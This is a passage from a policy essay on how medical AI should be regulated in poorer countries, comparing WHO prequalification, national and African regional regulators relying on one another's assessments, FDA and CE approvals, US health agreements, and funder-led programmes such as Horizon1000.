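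The hash would stop a seller from passing off a different model as the certified one. But it would make the problem of updates worse, because even a minor correction changes the hash and so requires a new certificate, unless WHO had approved the change in advance. The scheme also depends on developers wanting a certificate. Vaccine makers open their files because large buyers insist on it. The maker of a general chatbot that disclaims medical use has no such buyer, and nurses can use the chatbot without anyone's approval.

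Mateen and colleagues also describe a more modest reform that would keep the present programme. WHO would keep checking whether companies follow international standards for quality management, software and AI, but manufacturers could propose new types of product without waiting for an invitation, as makers of mosquito nets and insecticides already can. That would weaken donors' influence over what the programme covers, although WHO would need a way to turn down products that few countries want.

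Mateen and colleagues would also change the rule on monitoring. WHO prequalifies a vaccine only if the country that makes it has a functioning regulator. For AI, they would let a country that uses the product rely on WHO's assessment only if that country's regulator could detect and respond to problems after the software came into use. They are right that a one-off test cannot reveal what goes wrong two years later. But a demanding version of this rule would deny the shared assessment to the countries least able to carry out their own, and it would not stop their clinics from using the software. WHO could begin by requiring only an office that receives reports of harm, a list of the clinics using each version, and the legal power to make clinics stop using it.

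## The case for national and regional regulators

Only a state can order a clinic to switch software off or prosecute a company that lied about its tests. WHO can take a product off its list, and a funder can stop paying for it, but neither has those powers. Supporters of national regulators think that whoever holds them should also decide which tools to allow. They accept help with the assessment from WHO, a foreign regulator or a regional agency, as long as the government of the patients' country makes the decision.

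Whether TB software that misses two cases in 20 is worth having depends on who reads the X-rays now, how many clinics can do sputum tests and what else the money could buy. A health ministry can find these things out more easily than an assessor in Geneva or Washington, which is part of the case for letting national and regional regulators decide.

The case for national regulators also rests on accountability. People in Malawi can vote against a government that let in a dangerous product, or take it to court. They have no such power over the FDA, whose decisions may affect them just as much. This argument is weaker in countries without free elections, and even in democracies people with TB tend to be poor and have little influence. But patients still have more influence over their own government than over a foreign one.

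### Borrowing an assessment without giving up the decision

Many of these governments have nobody who can judge medical AI. They can still decide whether to allow it through reliance, in which a regulator uses another regulator's assessment to make its own decision. WHO distinguishes this from recognition, in which one regulator simply accepts another's decision. A relying regulator may still reach a different conclusion because it remains fully responsible for its own decision, as DevelopmentAid's *WHO releases first interim list of regulatory authorities for medical devices* (2026) explains.

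A foreign assessor of TB software can establish whether the developer kept its test images separate from its training images, and how it controls new versions. Those answers are the same in every country. But the national regulator has to find out for itself whether the software works with the older X-ray machines in a particular district, and whether patients who score high will get a sputum test. It also has to check that the version on offer is the one the foreign assessor examined.

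Relying on trusted foreign reviews saves a lot of work. Suppose a regulator receives 40 applications a year and has three assessors, who together can work 132 weeks. If a full review takes eight weeks of one assessor's time, they can finish 16. If checking a trusted foreign review takes two weeks, they can handle 32 applications that way and review the other eight in full.

The theory's weak point is that responsibility means little if the regulator can't tell a good assessment from a bad one. An official who signs whatever the FDA has approved exercises authority in name only. To judge the FDA's assessment, the official needs the full report, which a company may prefer not to share, and enough training to notice, for example, that none of the patients in the study had HIV. A country that relies on foreign assessments therefore needs less expertise of its own, but it still needs some.

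Richer countries use reliance too. BioSpectrum Asia's *Malaysia and Singapore sign MoU to fast track medical device market access* (2025) describes a six-month pilot to speed up registration of all but the lowest-risk devices. In February 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a "playbook" on setting up reliance schemes. The draft received more than 400 comments, according to IMDRF (2026).

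### Depo-Provera

In 1967 the American company Upjohn applied to sell Depo-Provera, an injection that prevents pregnancy for three months, as a contraceptive in the United States. The FDA did not approve it for that use until 1992.

The US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve the contraceptive injection Depo-Provera in 1978, partly because beagles given the drug had developed breast tumours. It also doubted that many American women needed the injection when they could choose other contraceptives, and it worried about harm to the fetus if the injection failed. A board of inquiry heard the case again in 1983 and advised against approval the next year, mainly because the human data were too poor to show whether the drug caused cancer. By then more than 80 countries had allowed the drug, and Britain licensed it for long-term use in 1984.

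The American refusal had no legal force abroad, and the FDA's commissioner, Donald Kennedy, acknowledged that the balance of benefit and risk might be different elsewhere. But the refusal still affected supply. US law then barred companies from exporting drugs that the FDA had not approved, so Upjohn supplied other countries from a factory in Belgium. The US aid agency, a leading donor of contraceptives, convened an expert panel that recommended sending the drug, but the agency would not send one that the FDA had rejected. Ministries that wanted Depo-Provera had to buy it or get it from another donor, such as the UN's population fund.

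Each side accused the other of a double standard. Opponents, including the National Women's Health Network in the United States, objected that poor women abroad were getting a drug the FDA considered too risky for Americans. Supporters thought withholding it was the double standard. American women could choose among several other methods and give birth in a hospital, but officials were applying a judgement about Americans to women who often could do neither.

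Reliance helps here because the FDA had different kinds of reasons. If the drug caused breast cancer, it would do so in Thailand as well as in the United States, so a Thai regulator had good reason to take the beagle studies seriously. But the FDA's view that American women had little need of the injection was not evidence about Thai women's needs. A careful regulator could have used the FDA's work on cancer while making its own assessment of need.

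The evidence on cancer eventually came from countries that had not waited for the FDA. A WHO study in Kenya, Mexico and Thailand, published in 1991, found little or no overall increase in breast cancer among women who had used the drug, and this helped persuade the FDA to approve it. Supporters of national regulators think this vindicates the countries that made their own decision, while opponents saw confirmation that women in poorer countries had served as test subjects for a drug Americans would get once it seemed safe. The opponents had a point, because the women had accepted a risk that nobody could measure at the time. The drug was also not harmless. In 2004 the FDA added its strongest type of warning, about bone loss, and later studies linked long use to meningioma, a usually benign brain tumour.

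Southern and eastern Africa also had to consider whether the Depo-Provera injection made women more likely to catch HIV, a question that hardly arose in the United States. A regulator that relied on the 1992 American approval would have had no answer. A trial of 7,829 women in Eswatini, Kenya, South Africa and Zambia, reported in 2019, found no substantial difference in HIV risk between Depo-Provera and two other contraceptive methods.

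National authority did not always serve the women concerned. Zimbabwe's first government after independence banned Depo-Provera in 1981. It had some reason to, since family planning workers under white minority rule had given the drug to Black women, sometimes without proper consent. But many women wanted the injection, and the sociologist Amy Kaler has argued that the ban also suited men who resented a contraceptive their wives could use in secret.

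### How WHO rates device regulators

A team that is good at judging tablets may never have examined software, so WHO has a separate benchmarking tool for device regulation. Regulators usually begin by scoring themselves, sometimes with WHO's help. WHO then sends assessors for a formal benchmarking, and the regulator works through a plan to fix whatever they find. WHO (2025) counts 250 detailed criteria:

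| Maturity level | Criteria at that level | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 42 | 75 |
| 3 | 121 | 196 |
| 4 | 54 | 250 |

The step to level 3 is by far the largest. In December 2025, Mateen and colleagues reported that no regulator in sub-Saharan Africa had reached level 3 for devices.

That still appears to be true a year later, despite good progress on medicines. Channel Africa's *African Health Ministers adopt new medical regulatory strategy* reports that the number of level 3 regulators in WHO's African region rose from one in 2018 to eight in 2025. Mozambique became the tenth on the whole continent in August 2026, according to allAfrica's *Mozambique Achieves Who Ml3 for 'Having Well-Functioning Regulatory System'* (2026). However, its rating covers medicines and imported vaccines.

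Nigeria is the furthest along with devices. WHO formally benchmarked its regulator, the National Agency for Food and Drug Administration and Control (NAFDAC), in November 2024. According to WHO, follow-up sessions took place in August and October 2025. NAFDAC (2026) described the assessment as still under way. In March 2026, *Participation in IMDRF*, by a NAFDAC director (Ade-Abolade, 2026), listed level 3 as an objective but gave no result. *World Health Organization Update* (Prat, 2026) reports that WHO has helped Senegal with a self-assessment, which is an earlier step in the process. For comparison, WHO gave Singapore level 4 for devices after an assessment visit in February 2026.

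Mateen and colleagues' claim that only Ghana's regulator systematically reviews medical AI is harder to check. Darko, one of the three, used to run that regulator, and "systematically" can be interpreted in different ways. South Africa's regulator published requirements for AI-enabled devices in 2025, but this does not show that it examines every product against them.

#### The interim list

A regulator that wants to rely on others needs to know which ones to trust. In July 2026, WHO published its first interim list of device regulators for this purpose (WHO, 2026). The 12 entries are Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European network, Japan, Russia, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list includes no regulator from Africa or South Asia.

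WHO's list of regulators replaces its older category of "stringent" regulators, which were mostly from rich countries and whose approvals it trusted. WHO wants membership to depend on measured performance, but it has not yet measured most of these regulators. It compiled the interim list from regulators already recognised under its prequalification programme and those on the management committee of the regulators' forum. The interim list will stay in force until five years after WHO publishes its guidance on evaluating candidates, and until then a place on it mainly shows that a regulator is well established.

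A relying country can also learn little from the list about a regulator's experience with AI. WHO has designated each regulator for "medical devices" in general and will settle the precise scope later, so a regulator could be listed for its work on pacemakers and test kits but have little experience with software that reads X-rays. WHO makes users responsible for how they use the list and accepts no liability for damage. In its announcement *The World Health Organization publishes list containing regulatory authorities for medical devices* (2026), Brazil's regulator, Anvisa, also tells users to consider the specific context.

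### What six countries require

Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, Nigeria, South Africa and India regulate medical AI mainly through their general device laws, with data protection law alongside.

| Country | Who authorises | What a foreign company needs | Data law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | Food and Drugs Authority | Product registration and a local agent | Data Protection Act 2012 |
| Kenya | Pharmacy and Poisons Board | Product registration and a local representative | Data Protection Act 2019, Digital Health Act 2023 |
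| Rwanda | Rwanda Food and Drugs Authority | Product registration and a local representative | 2021 law: personal data stay in Rwanda unless the authorities permit otherwise |
| Nigeria | NAFDAC | Product registration through a Nigerian company | Data Protection Act 2023 |
| South Africa | South African Health Products Regulatory Authority | A licensed local importer or distributor, with a named representative | Protection of Personal Information Act 2013 |
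| India | Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation | An import licence, held by an agent in India | Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 |

All six require someone within reach of their courts to take responsibility for the product. A company that ignores letters from regulators in Accra or Kigali will find it harder to ignore the prosecution of its own agent. National approval has this advantage over WHO's list. But a local agent may be a small importer who knows nothing about how the software works and can't afford to compensate anyone.

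The laws are less specific about local validation, meaning a test on the country's own patients. Registration rules usually specify what kind of evidence a company must submit and let the regulator decide whether foreign results are enough. India's Medical Devices Rules of 2017 are unusually explicit. For a new kind of device, the regulator may waive an Indian clinical study if the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada or Japan has approved the product and it has been on sale there for at least two years. There must also be no reason to expect it to perform differently in Indian patients, and the company must promise a study after launch.

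India's waiver writes reliance on foreign regulators into law, but it was designed for physical devices. A hip implant that has been on sale for two years is still the same implant, whereas an AI developer may have replaced its software several times in that period. There is also often good reason to expect AI to perform differently in another population, so an Indian official who read the waiver's conditions strictly would seldom grant it for AI.

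Data protection law fills part of the gap. *Data science and artificial intelligence for maternal, newborn and child health*, a review of work in Africa, reports that African countries often govern AI through data protection acts or existing institutions because few have policies specific to AI. Kenya's and South Africa's acts restrict fully automated decisions that substantially affect a person, with exceptions. If TB software sends a woman home without anyone looking at her X-ray, her lawyer could argue that it made such a decision. The software WHO intends to prequalify replaces the human reader, so if a court agreed, the software's main use could be unlawful unless an exception applied. Legislators were probably thinking more of loans and insurance when they wrote these acts, and health ministries would do well to clarify how they apply to diagnostic software before a case reaches court.

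The rules are also changing quickly. NAFDAC published dedicated device regulations in 2024, and Ade-Abolade reported that by March 2026 it was already revising them to match the international forum's principles. The Pharmacy Council of Nigeria's *Inspection, Registration and Licensing of Medical Device Facility Regulations, 2026* (2026) separately govern premises, so a supplier in Nigeria may have to satisfy two bodies. Ghana's regulator joined the forum as an affiliate in September 2025, according to MedTech Europe's *Updates from the international Medical Device Regulators forum* (2025). The WHO Regional Office for Africa's *WHO and UNDP support Ghana to integrate artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Ghana's health ministry is rewriting its digital health strategy for 2023 to 2027, which did not originally cover AI.

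### Pooling the work across Africa

The African Union has 55 member states, and few of them could staff a team for medical AI. The African Medicines Agency, based in Kigali, is meant to pool the expertise they have. By October 2026, 34 states had ratified its treaty (allAfrica, *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty*, 2026). That month the agency presented its committees of scientific and regulatory experts (allAfrica, *African Medicines Agency Names Expert Committees to Strengthen Drug Regulation*, 2026). It also opened one hub to train regulators and another to help manufacturers prepare applications (allAfrica, *African Medicines Agency Opens Key Regulatory Hubs in Kigali*, 2026).

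The agency's powers are modest. Darko, its director general, wrote in The New Times' *Building Africa's Pharmaceutical Future Starts With Regulation* (2026) that the agency will connect and strengthen national regulators without replacing them or removing national sovereignty. The advice its hub gives to manufacturers is non-binding. A favourable opinion from the agency would therefore be more like a place on WHO's list than a European medicines licence, which is valid in every member state. Supporters of national authority will welcome that, but manufacturers may not, because they would still have to apply in dozens of countries.

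WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026), the department's annual report, sets out a long-term transition from prequalification to national and regional capacity, which makes the agency more important. The report also records that 35 experienced staff left the department after aid cuts. A country that planned to rely on WHO indefinitely would be taking a risk, although the same cuts make it harder to train the regulators who are supposed to take over.

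#### Health data

Regulators also need data to test software on. In October 2026 African Union member states validated a continental framework for governing health data, according to a statement by the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) published on allAfrica as *AU Member States Validate African Continental Health Data Governance Framework* (2026). The framework would guide countries in writing their own laws. It proposes a federated system, in which countries could share information securely across borders while keeping control of their own records.

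This could be useful for medical AI. If Kenya, Rwanda and Zambia each held a set of chest X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, a developer could send its software to all three and receive only the scores. Each country would learn how well the software performed on its own patients, and the developer could not train on the images. The framework does not require this use, and it is not yet in force. Africa CDC still has to incorporate the agreed amendments, and it expects the African Union to consider the text in 2027. Governments would then have to put it into practice.

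#### HealthAI's network

HealthAI, a non-profit organisation in Geneva, runs a Global Regulatory Network in which governments share methods for assessing health AI. Devex's *No health reform without better AI governance* reports that ten countries had signed up. The network is meant to let them develop standards together while each still assesses tools for its own conditions. That account relies on HealthAI's chief executive, who was encouraging other countries to join.

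The programme for the network's London forum on 18 November included speakers from India, Singapore, the United Kingdom and Zambia, and the trial launch of a public directory of AI products registered in some member countries (HealthAI, 2026). A directory could save a small regulator a lot of time, since an official in Lusaka could see that Singapore had registered a product and ask for the file. It could also mislead, because "registered" may mean a long examination in one country and a completed form in another. HealthAI has no power to approve or ban products, so the network's value depends on how candidly its members share what they find, including which products they rejected.

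### Whether separate reviews delay access

The most common complaint about national approval is that it makes patients wait. *Capacity building in medicines development and regulation in Africa* reports that sub-Saharan countries authorised new medicines on average four to seven years after a rich country had, and attributes this partly to separate national reviews with different requirements. The delay also includes any time before the company applied, so regulators are not responsible for all of it.

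In *Improving the efficiency of the regulatory approvals of HIV in vitro diagnostics*, Steuerwald, Blair and colleagues (2025) argue that fragmented regulation of diagnostic tests ultimately harms patients. One person they consulted said that approval in a single country could take 36 months. Some regulators, including those of Kenya, Nigeria and Tanzania, review every device before sale, however low its risk, while the FDA and others concentrate on the riskier ones. Companies may skip small countries altogether because of the cost of approval. Several members of the team work for Roche, Abbott and Beckman Coulter, which sell diagnostic tests and would gain from lighter rules. But Darko, a career regulator, agrees that fragmentation ultimately harms patients.

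Reliance can remove much of this delay. Prat reports a median of 71 days to register diagnostic tests through WHO's collaborative procedure, in which national regulators use WHO's confidential reports. If good TB software would find 1,000 additional patients a year, 3,000 people would miss the chance to be diagnosed during a three-year review, compared with about 195 during a 71-day review.

The remaining question is whether a country may insist on a local test. Steuerwald and colleagues, citing WHO, argue that regulators should not require new clinical studies without a compelling scientific reason. The people they consulted accepted, however, that shorter tests may be appropriate where there are real differences between countries. For AI that reads images, differences in equipment and patients are often a compelling reason. The test need not take long if a programme can use stored X-rays.

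### Whether small regulators can stand up to large companies

A regulator with a handful of device specialists may face a company with hundreds of engineers and lawyers. The regulator may depend on application fees, and its officials may hope to work for the companies they regulate. *Substandard and Falsified Medicines, Regulatory Capacity and Public Health* finds that nearly every African state has some kind of medicines authority, but that most of their operations are limited or inadequate.

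Even a large country's regulator can be captured by industry, as India found. In 2012 a parliamentary committee reported that India's drug regulator had approved 31 new drugs in under three years without trials on Indian patients. Some of the expert letters recommending approval were so alike that the committee suspected the manufacturers had drafted them. This is strong evidence that a national regulator can fail the people it serves. It is also some evidence that national regulators can be held accountable, because India's parliament could demand the files and publish what it found, a power it would not have had over a foreign agency.

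General chatbots are harder to regulate, since their makers may have no office, agent or paying customer in the country. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, and the company withdrew ChatGPT there for about a month while it made changes. But Italy is a large market inside the European Union. If Malawi gave the same order, OpenAI might leave the country or ignore the order. *Exploring Perceptions of Leveraging AI to Improve Outcomes*, a study of reproductive health in sub-Saharan Africa, warns that weak rules on AI there may reinforce such imbalances of power. The 34 members of the African Medicines Agency would have more influence if they took a common position, but they would have to agree on it themselves because the agency can't impose one.

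### When a government is in a hurry

A government may want a tool too much to judge it fairly. A minister who has promised AI in every clinic by the next election may also oversee the regulator that examines it. Russia registered its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before the main trial had begun, and India authorised Covaxin in January 2021 without efficacy results from its own large trial. Both vaccines later did well in published trials, but neither government could have known that when it acted. Russia's health ministry is now on WHO's interim list, so countries that rely on listed regulators have reason to check how a regulator reached a particular decision, rather than trust the listing alone.

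Haste is sometimes defensible. Waiting for perfect evidence during an epidemic also leads to deaths, and a government is entitled to weigh that risk against the risk of acting too soon. Some people go further and recommend light regulation for AI in general. The review of maternal and child health mentions their favourite example, M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile money service, which grew quickly under limited early regulation. M-Pesa is a poor comparison for a tool used to decide who gets a TB test, because a company can refund a lost payment, but nobody can undo the harm when a patient goes undiagnosed for months, grows sicker and infects her family.

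Governments can keep the power to choose between speed and safety while making it harder to abuse. The regulator should not report to the official who is buying the software, and it should publish the reasons for its decisions, including which foreign assessment it relied on and what it checked locally. If ministers overrule it, they should have to do so in public and under their own names.

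## The case for relying on foreign approvals, developers and funders

In practice, foreign regulators, funders and developers often set the standard for a clinic's software, rather than WHO or the national regulator. A hospital may buy a program because it has FDA clearance or a CE mark. A TB programme that depends on grants buys what its funder will pay for, and a nurse who consults a chatbot relies on whatever tests its developer chose to run. Some people defend these arrangements as the best available until poorer countries have stronger regulators.

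Supporters of relying on foreign approvals, developers and funders point first to their expertise and money. The FDA has authorised more than 1,300 AI devices, while many regulators have never examined one. Developers know their own models better than any outsider. Large funders can pay for trials and refuse to buy from companies that hide their results. Repeating this work in every country would be expensive and would delay useful tools. People already use some of these tools, so somebody's standard has to apply to them now.

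Whether a local review is worth the delay depends on how quickly the country would otherwise notice a bad tool. Suppose ten foreign-approved tools reach a country at once. Nine of them would each find 200 patients a year whom clinics now miss, and the tenth would make clinics miss 1,000 a year whom they now find. A year-long local review that caught the bad tool would lead to 1,800 missed diagnoses, because clinics couldn't use the nine good tools during that year. Without the review, the bad tool would lead to 1,000 missed diagnoses if the country withdrew it after a year. If nobody noticed the problem for three years, it would lead to 3,000, and the review would have been the better choice.

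Some regulators want to rely more on foreign approvals. An official of Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board told Kenya News Agency (2025) that the board was looking at ways to avoid registering products already registered in the United States. Developers and funders mostly argue for speed. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) describes a growing gap between what AI can do and what people get from it. In *Paul E. Farmer Butaro Dialogues on Health Equity and Innovation* (2026), Gates told an audience in Rwanda that AI would mainly benefit rich countries if left to the market, and that this "would be a great injustice". He wants AI to reach overstretched African health workers from the beginning.

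Neither OpenAI nor Gates argues that developers or funders should have the final say on safety. Gates expects African institutions to work out, for example, whether a model understands local languages well enough. But the people calling for speed also supply the models and the money, which gives them a lot of influence over how much testing is done before the models are used.

### What an American approval shows

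The case for relying on foreign approvals depends on rich countries having one high standard that others can borrow. The FDA judges most AI devices by whether they are "substantially equivalent" to a product already on sale. The developer has to submit some performance data but usually doesn't have to run a trial on patients. The older product may have reached the market the same way.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They counted outcomes such as death, serious illness, readmission to hospital and quality of life as patient-centred.

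| Evidence found | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| FDA authorisation | 1,357 | 100% |
| A registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted in the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| A trial of patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

In radiology, the field that includes TB software, only three of 1,059 devices had a registered trial. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and 23 took place only in the United States. A ministry usually could not learn from these trials how a product performs in rural clinics.

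Three is probably an undercount. The researchers found registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries, some of which they could not open, and their automated literature search may have missed studies that didn't name the product. Even if the true number were ten times higher, about 98% of the devices would still have no such trial. A better objection is that many of them don't need one. Nobody would run a trial measuring deaths for software that sharpens a scan. But software that decides who gets a TB test can affect whether a patient lives, and a ministry can't tell from FDA clearance whether anyone has checked for that effect.

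#### Software the FDA leaves alone

Some clinical software reaches American hospitals without FDA review. A 2016 law exempts decision support from device regulation if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines, and it must advise health professionals. Those professionals must be able to examine the basis for its advice, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. In January 2026, the FDA narrowed its oversight of such tools and said it would not enforce the device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

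TB software analyses images, so it remains a device. But a language model that helps doctors apply treatment guidelines may qualify for the exemption, in which case other countries would have no FDA approval to rely on. The exemption is also based on the assumption that the user can judge the advice. That assumption fails if a community health worker with a few weeks' training uses the same software, so a ministry should not take the lack of American regulation as evidence that the software is low-risk.

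Poor software can also reach American patients when it is unregulated. Epic, a maker of electronic records, supplied hospitals with a sepsis prediction model that the FDA had not cleared. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an independent evaluation in which the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

#### Utah's prescribing pilots

American states can also set their own rules, and Utah now lets AI prescribe. In a pilot that began in January 2026, Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines, and physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class. On 5 October the state began a second pilot, in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the AI can choose only from a short list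 of skin treatments. A physician must approve each of the first 100 prescriptions before the patient gets it. Physicians review the next 400 after they are issued, and then a weekly sample.

This would catch common mistakes more reliably than rare ones. If the AI made a dangerous mistake in one prescription in 100, physicians who recognised every such mistake would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one in the first 100 prescriptions and a 99% chance in the first 500. For a mistake that occurred once in 1,000 prescriptions, the chances would be about 10% and 39%.

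A country with few doctors could run a similar scheme. A doctor in the capital could review 500 decisions in 25 hours, at three minutes each. The conditions that make the pilot fairly safe would be harder to copy. Acne is seldom dangerous, the list of treatments is short, and an American patient whose skin gets worse can usually see a doctor. An AI that decided which feverish children should get antibiotics would need much more checking.

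### What a CE mark shows

Europe's AI Act adds to the device law behind the CE mark. Its high-risk rules cover AI medical devices that an outside body must assess, including most software used for diagnosis or treatment. Makers will have to manage risks, use suitable training data, keep records and design the product for human oversight. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these rules were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed August 2028. The Commission has also proposed leaving most of these requirements to device law, so the final rules for medical AI could be rather different.

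For now, a CE mark on a medical AI product shows that it meets the device rules, not the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Even when those requirements apply, they will cover systems sold or used in the European Union, wherever the maker is based, so a German company that sold a tool only in Kenya would not have to meet them. This resembles the old gap in European export law that MSF's pharmacists found for medicines.

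Vara, which looks for breast cancer in mammograms, is an example of what a CE mark can rest on. In Germany two radiologists read each image, and in October 2025 Vara was certified as an independent "second reader". In *Trustworthy AI in Health*, Colbert, Druga and colleagues report that the certification depended largely on a study in German screening centres that the developer helped to fund and write. Radiologists who used the software found more cancers, but the software also missed some. The company is now extending its work to Egypt and India, but Colbert and colleagues found no published results from either country.

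Vara may well work in Egypt, but the German study tested it alongside radiologists in a well-organised screening programme. That evidence would not cover its use in an Egyptian hospital with only one radiologist, or none.

Even a product's name can mislead, because an approval may cover only one version of the product. In 2021 the FDA cleared a version of qXR that checks the position of a breathing tube on an X-ray. A salesman could then have truthfully told a health ministry that qXR was "FDA-cleared", but that clearance would not have helped the ministry judge whether qXR can find TB.

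### American health agreements

The United States has begun asking poorer countries to recognise its approvals. In September 2025 it adopted a global health strategy under which it negotiates agreements with each country that receives American health aid, as KFF's *America First MOU Bilateral Global Health Agreements* (2026) explains. At least 33 countries have signed one, according to The Standard's *Kenya, US seal Sh325b health deal as G2G funding model takes effect*.

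U.S. Government and Government of Kenya's *Cooperation Framework* (2025) states that Kenya "intends to apply reliance principles in recognizing U.S. FDA approvals" and emergency authorisations. By 31 December 2026, these are to serve as "a basis for authorizing corresponding health products in Kenya". A narrower clause covers outbreaks, when Kenya intends to treat the FDA's approval or emergency authorisation of a countermeasure as "a sufficient basis" for using it, in accordance with Kenyan law.

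Kenya's health deal with the US makes recognition of FDA approvals subject to the Kenyan regulator's own review processes and to a check of "product sameness", according to Radio Generation's *Kenya to accept FDA-cleared medicines under new US health deal*. This is weaker than The Star's *Kenya to rely on FDA for medical products approvals* (2025) suggested when it reported that the regulator would now be implementing American decisions. The sameness check establishes whether the product on sale in Kenya is the one the FDA reviewed, but that product may still perform badly on Kenyan patients.

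Neither clause mentions AI. "Health products" could include software. But most AI devices have FDA clearance, which is legally distinct from approval, so Kenya could argue that the clause does not cover them. Kenya would benefit from settling this before a company asks.

Elsewhere in the agreement, the two governments intend to add machine-learning decision support to TaifaCare, a records system that Kenya plans to extend to 8,000 health facilities by 2028. The United States intends to spend $175 million on Kenya's data systems as a whole. The plans for these systems call for cybersecurity but set no accuracy standard for the decision support. A tool built into a national records system could reach far more patients than most imported devices, and it would not need FDA approval, so Kenya might have no approval to recognise.

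Commercial interests are part of the American strategy. As quoted in The Star, the strategy calls for wider access to emerging markets for American companies' medicines, and for diplomats to reduce barriers by ensuring that countries recognise FDA-approved products. The U.S. Department of State's *MOU Template Companion Guide*, written for American negotiators, lists "regulatory harmonization" as an example of a request that would further American interests. This doesn't make the FDA's scientific work less reliable, but the American officials who ask a country to accept that work are also promoting exports.

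Public Citizen, which opposed the placebo trials of AZT, compared nine of the agreements with the American template in *Trump Administration Global Health Agreements*. It reports that most countries accepted the outbreak clause but several removed or softened the broader one. Rwanda added a reference to "mutual recognition and reliance" to its outbreak clause. Public Citizen objects that the recognition is one-way and knows of no earlier case in which the United States made such recognition a condition of health aid.

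The changes show that governments could bargain, though not from a strong position. The United States intended to pay 28,668 Kenyan health workers in 2026, and a minister who might lose them would hesitate to refuse a clause about regulation. The United States also works with Africa's regulators collectively. In June, FDA (2026) announced a statement of cooperation with the African Medicines Agency that covers reliance, among other subjects. The African Medicines Agency is a better partner on reliance than a single ministry negotiating over its health workers' pay.

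### What funders require

A funder can set a standard without any legal authority, as PEPFAR did with generic HIV medicines. The Global Fund does the same for TB software by listing three computer-aided detection (CAD) products. Recipients may buy others, but most programme managers will choose from the list if buying another product takes months of paperwork. In 2025 the list was shorter than WHO's, so a product could have WHO's support and still be harder to buy.

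The Global Fund has a reasonable claim to set such rules because it sells no software and can turn a supplier away. Donors hold half the votes on its board, and recipient governments, charities and affected communities hold the other half, so the people it serves have more say there than they do at the FDA. But its purchasing rules are a check on quality, and a ministry can't use them to decide whether CAD is a better use of the grant than more sputum tests, or which cut-off suits its patients.

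#### Horizon1000

In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon1000, a plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics and the surrounding communities by 2028, starting in Rwanda. *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health* (Jerving, 2026) reports that Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria will follow. The partners have committed up to $50 million in cash, technology and technical support, or up to $50,000 per clinic.

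It is less clear who decides whether the tools are safe. The partners say the tools will follow national clinical guidelines and be "optimized for accuracy, privacy, and security", GeekWire reports. OpenAI promises to judge success by what improves care, but its announcement gives no acceptance standard and doesn't name anyone who could stop the programme. According to a news summary, The Gentle Light's *Bill Gates and OpenAI back $50mn AI rollout for African health clinics*, the Gates Foundation will monitor and audit the models and introduce features gradually. That is better than no audit, but the foundation would be auditing a programme it sponsors.

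It is sensible to require a model to follow national guidelines, because Rwandan doctors wrote their country's guidelines for diseases found in Rwanda and the drugs its clinics stock. But a model can follow a guideline in 95 consultations and give a made-up dose in the next five. A safety standard would have to state how many such errors are acceptable and what the nurse would have done without the model.

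The partners also stress that the tools will "support health workers, not replace them", as Gates wrote in a post that KT Press reprinted as *Expanding access to health care through AI* (2026). This makes the programme safer only if the workers can spot bad advice, as experienced nurses often can, at least for common illnesses.

There is little public reporting on Horizon1000's progress. A commentary on allAfrica expected the first phase to cover dozens of clinics. In July, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) still described the deployment as a plan that would start with a Rwandan pilot, and it gave no results. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* reports mixed results from Kenyan studies of another AI tool for clinicians, so a good model will not necessarily improve care in Horizon1000.

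Who sets such criteria will soon matter more. Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*, reports that the foundation will spend at least $1 billion over two years on AI for health workers, farmers and teachers. Its chief executive said the savings from AI cannot make up for the billions governments have cut from global health. A ministry that has just lost much of its aid may find it hard to turn down a free tool, even one it would not have bought.

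### Chatbots and their terms of use

When a health worker uses a general chatbot, its developer is often the only body that has tested it. The developer decides what to test, what score is good enough and when to release the next version. Some developers run tests that few national regulators could organise. OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, uses criteria written by 262 physicians, who between them had practised in 60 countries, to judge a model's answers in 5,000 health conversations.

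But most of the conversations in HealthBench were artificial, and another model graded the answers. A high score shows that a model writes answers doctors approve of, but not what a tired nurse does with those answers or what happens to the patient. HealthBench was also not an acceptance standard, because OpenAI did not commit to withholding models that scored below a certain level.

Terms of use work more like a rule, but they bind the user. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid using its services to give tailored medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Taken literally, this forbids a community health worker to use ChatGPT to advise a patient when no nurse or doctor is involved, which is when the worker most needs help. OpenAI has little way of knowing whether a professional is involved, so the policy probably protects the company more than the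 patient.

In its general terms as of 2025, OpenAI also told users not to treat its answers as a substitute for professional advice, and limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous year. For a nurse with a free account, the limit was $100. The patient has not agreed to these terms and may not know that the nurse consulted a chatbot.

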